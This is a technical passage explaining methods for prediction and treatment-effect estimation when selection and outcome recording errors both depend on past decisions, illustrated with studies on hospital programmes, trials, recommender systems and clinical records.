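*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) combines the two corrections to handle a harder problem, where a past decision affected both what happened to a person and how accurately someone recorded it. In the paper's example, a hospital chooses which patients to enrol in a programme for people at high risk. A patient who isn't enrolled might have a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. Treatment in the programme might prevent the heart attack, but a doctor might diagnose one by mistake.

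Let D be 1 for enrolled patients and 0 for the rest. Let Y_d be the true outcome a patient would have under decision d, and Ỹ_d the outcome that would go into the records. The aim is to predict Y_d for all patients, but the records contain Ỹ_d only for those who received decision d. Guerdan and colleagues make four assumptions:

- *Measurement error*: Ỹ ⊥ X | Y, D. The error rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ may differ between decisions, but not between patients with the same decision and true outcome. Under each decision, they sum to less than 1.
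- *Consistency*: a patient who received decision d has the true outcome Y_d and the recorded outcome Ỹ_d.
- *Ignorability*: among patients with the same features, the decision is independent of Y₀, Y₁, Ỹ₀ and Ỹ₁.
- *Positivity*: every patient had some chance of each decision.

Ignorability and positivity correspond to the independence and overlap conditions for weighting. The weight for decision d is

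w(x) = P(D = d) / P(D = d | X = x)

This is an inverse propensity weight, rescaled to average 1 among the patients who received decision d. The surrogate loss ℓ̃ is Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss, with the error rates for decision d. The product has the right average:

E[w(X) ℓ̃(f(X), Ỹ) | D = d] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y_d)]

By ignorability, patients with features x who received decision d have outcomes representative of all patients with features x. Averaging ℓ̃ over the recording errors gives the ordinary loss on the true outcome, and weighting doesn't interfere with this because w(x) is the same for all these patients. However, some values of x are too common among patients who received d. By Bayes' rule, w(x) equals the frequency of x among all patients divided by its frequency among those who received d, so weighting restores the distribution of x among all patients.

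The noise is still class-conditional within each decision. Across all patients, it can depend on the features, for example if doctors mostly enrol older people and enrolment changes the error rates. The method can handle this because the data include who enrolled. It does not work if coders miss more heart attacks in older patients than in younger patients who received the same decision.

### Health costs as a measure of need

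Guerdan and colleagues looked for such differences in data from a 2019 audit by Obermeyer and colleagues. The audited algorithm helped choose patients for a high-risk care programme by predicting their medical costs, although the programme was meant for those with the greatest medical need. Guerdan and colleagues treated the number of active chronic conditions as the true measure of need. They split both measures into high and low at the 55th percentile, the cut-off used for the programme's enrolment recommendations.

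| Patients | Number | Low need but high cost (ρ₋) | High need but low cost (ρ₊) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Fewer than 1% of the patients enrolled, so the rates for all patients are almost the same as the rates for unenrolled patients. Using these rates for enrolled patients would give impossible probabilities. For example, an enrolled patient with low need has a 64% chance of high costs, which the correction would turn into a (0.64 − 0.37)/0.25 = 108% chance of high need.

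Closer supervision could explain the difference, because enrolled patients may receive more care, and so cost more, than others with equal need. But enrolment was not random, so enrolled patients may have been sicker in ways that a count of conditions misses, and would then have cost more even without the programme. The public data are also synthetic, made to preserve the statistical properties of the real records. Guerdan and colleagues ran the generator again on the released data and found similar rates, but they could not test how the difference affects a prediction model because the data lacked the necessary features.

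### Experiments with known answers

Guerdan and colleagues therefore simulated data with a single feature x. The chance of treatment rose from 15% to 85% as x increased, and the task was to predict the outcome without treatment. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with 60,000 cases, averaged over ten runs. All of these models learned the untreated outcome separately from the treated one.

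| Training method | ρ₊ = 0.4, ρ₋ = 0 | ρ₊ = 0.2, ρ₋ = 0.2 | ρ₊ = 0, ρ₋ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, no noise correction | 51.36 | 75.05 | 61.88 |
| Noise correction, true rates | 67.09 | 67.75 | 68.59 |
| Noise correction and weights, true values | 73.68 | 72.52 | 75.01 |
| Noise correction, estimated rates | 72.38 | 67.43 | 65.92 |
| Noise correction and weights, estimated values | 69.08 | 66.57 | 64.56 |
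| True outcomes | 77.08 | 76.98 | 76.90 |

When 40% of positives went unrecorded, the joint correction with true values came within 3.4 points of training on true outcomes. Separating treated from untreated cases also mattered, since a model trained on error-free outcomes from both groups together reached only 61.57%.

With equal error rates, the uncorrected model beat every corrected model. This fits the earlier result that symmetric noise leaves the threshold at 1/2. With unlimited data, the noise-corrected model without weights should make the same decisions as the uncorrected one, so its 7-point disadvantage probably comes from the difficulty of training with the corrected loss.

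The weights added about 5 to 7 points when the method used the true rates and weights, but this advantage disappeared when it had to estimate them. In the first column, the joint method then scored 69.08%, against 72.38% for noise correction alone. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this gap could be chance. In the other settings, including two that the table leaves out, the two methods were within 1.4 points of each other. The estimates came from anchor points that did exist in the simulation, so real data could be less favourable.

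Guerdan and colleagues also used data from two randomised trials. In Oregon, a lottery gave some people the chance to enrol in public health insurance, and the task was to predict a diagnosis of a chronic condition within a year. The other trial offered job training, and the task was to predict unemployment. They flipped some outcomes in the untreated groups and made the training data unrepresentative, for example by removing lottery winners with incomes above the poverty line. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so they compared each model's estimate of the average treatment effect with the effect in the trial, which was 1.5 percentage points in Oregon and −7.7 percentage points for job training.

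Noise correction with the true error rates did about as well as training on the unflipped outcomes, and adding weights made little difference. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their networks were flexible enough to make weights unnecessary. Another possible reason is that removing a whole income group left no lottery winners who could represent it. Models that ignored treatment estimated effects near zero. This looked accurate in Oregon, where the true effect was small, but not in the job-training data.

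When error rates were estimated, the results depended on the anchor assumption. In the Oregon data, a model trained on the true outcomes gave nobody in the uninsured group more than about an 85% chance of a diagnosis. An anchor method that assumes some people are certain to be positive would therefore estimate ρ₊ at 15% even if the labels were perfect. Estimates that relied on this assumption performed poorly on both trials. Combining a known base rate with cases at almost no risk worked well, but the true base rate is often unknown.

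### Errors in the rates and the weights multiply

In the clinic, suppose we use 0.15 instead of 0.2 for group B's selection probability. The joint correction then gives 50% positives instead of 40%. If our only mistake is using 0.4 instead of 0.3 for ρ₊, it gives 48%. With both mistakes it gives 60%, because the first multiplies the estimate by 1.25 and the second by 1.2.

*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) protects against one of these mistakes, a wrong selection probability. Users rate only some films, and their ratings may not reflect their real preferences. Li and colleagues put the noise-corrected loss into the doubly robust estimator, whose usual protection then holds only if the noise rates are right. In the clinic, good predictions would remove the effect of the wrong selection probability, but the wrong ρ₊ would still give 48%.

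They tested this on film ratings with simulated preferences and noise rates of ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.1. For a recommender that overrated some of the least-liked films, the estimated loss was off by 24% with no correction, 19% with the doubly robust estimator alone and 6.7% with noise correction alone. Using both methods reduced the error to 1.3% with the true noise rates, but only to 9.0% with estimated ones. This is partly because the simulated chances of liking a film ranged only from 0.1 to 0.9, so their anchor method would overestimate the noise rates as 0.27 and 0.17 even with unlimited data.

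Researchers can avoid estimating noise rates if they have some correct labels. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimates the quality of AI systems from an unrepresentative sample of human ratings and ratings by language models that imitate people with given characteristics. As in design-based supervised learning, the method uses the model ratings only as predictions, but it has to treat the human ratings as correct.

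### Hidden reasons for selection and varying error rates

Guerdan and colleagues' proof still holds when error rates vary with the features, if we know the rates at each x. The same is true of the unbiased loss on its own. *CleanRM* (2026) estimates such rates for each case with the help of a few clean labels, and uses them to train reward models, which learn from feedback to score a language model's answers.

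Selection is harder to correct for when the reasons behind it are unrecorded. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, in many cases because doctors withdrew life support. Those doctors may have acted on bedside signs missing from the data, which makes the assumptions behind weighting hard to justify. The study instead had three to five experts estimate each such patient's chance of recovery. These estimates fill in the missing labels, but their error rates can't be known because the outcome under continued treatment was never observed. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well gave very different probabilities for these 1,429.

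Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, allow weights to depend on the true class as well as the features. In the earlier court example, 12 of 60 released defendants missed their trial. If 40% of all 100 defendants would have missed trial had everyone been released, each missed trial should count 0.4/0.2 = 2 times and each attended trial 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. Kumagai and colleagues estimate such weights from noisy labels, but they need a small noisily labelled sample from the population of interest. They also need to know what share of the recorded positives, and of the recorded negatives, are truly positive. A court could get that sample only by releasing some defendants whom judges would normally detain.

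Another approach works when everyone has a possibly wrong label and a selected few also have a correct one. Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*, combine clinical diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease with brain autopsy results, which exist only for people who had agreed to an autopsy. They weight for selection and correct for errors in the diagnoses, but they assume that the error rates are the same for everyone and that selection depends only on recorded data.

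*Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) relaxes both assumptions. It analyses a trial in 30 children's clinics, where clinicians were supposed to discuss safe gun storage with parents and offer them a free cable lock. All the clinics had reminders in their record system, and half also received extra support. At about 47,000 visits, clinicians recorded whether they had done both, and 4,621 parents answered a survey about it. Parents who received the programme may have been more willing to answer.

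Suppose that 400 of 1,000 parents received the programme, and that half of those and a tenth of the others answer the survey. Among the 260 who answer, 77% received the programme, and weights based on recorded features cannot correct this overestimate. But if the clinician's entry does not itself affect who answers, the survey still gives the right error rates, because each rate concerns only parents with the same true outcome, and we can use those rates to calculate the true share without selection weights. If the rates are ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, and clinicians recorded delivery at 34% of all visits, the true share is (0.34 − 0.1)/0.6 = 40%.

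Isenberg and colleagues let the error rates depend on the treatment and on features such as clinic size. Among parents who said they had received the programme, clinicians had not recorded it for 42% in clinics with reminders only and 16% in clinics with extra support. The clinics were assigned at random, so this is better evidence that a decision can change error rates than the health-cost data provide. But each group had only 15 clinics, and some parents may have misremembered.

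In simulations with a true treatment effect of 17.6 points, leaving out features that affected the error rates made the estimate about 6 points too low. Weighting the correct labels alone also gave biased results, because selection depended on the outcome. In the real trial, the extra support raised delivery by an estimated 13.1 points according to the clinicians' records alone, 9.5 points with the weighted survey and 11.1 points with the new method. The 95% interval for the new method ran from −1.3 to 23.5 points, so the trial could not show which estimate was closest to the true effect.
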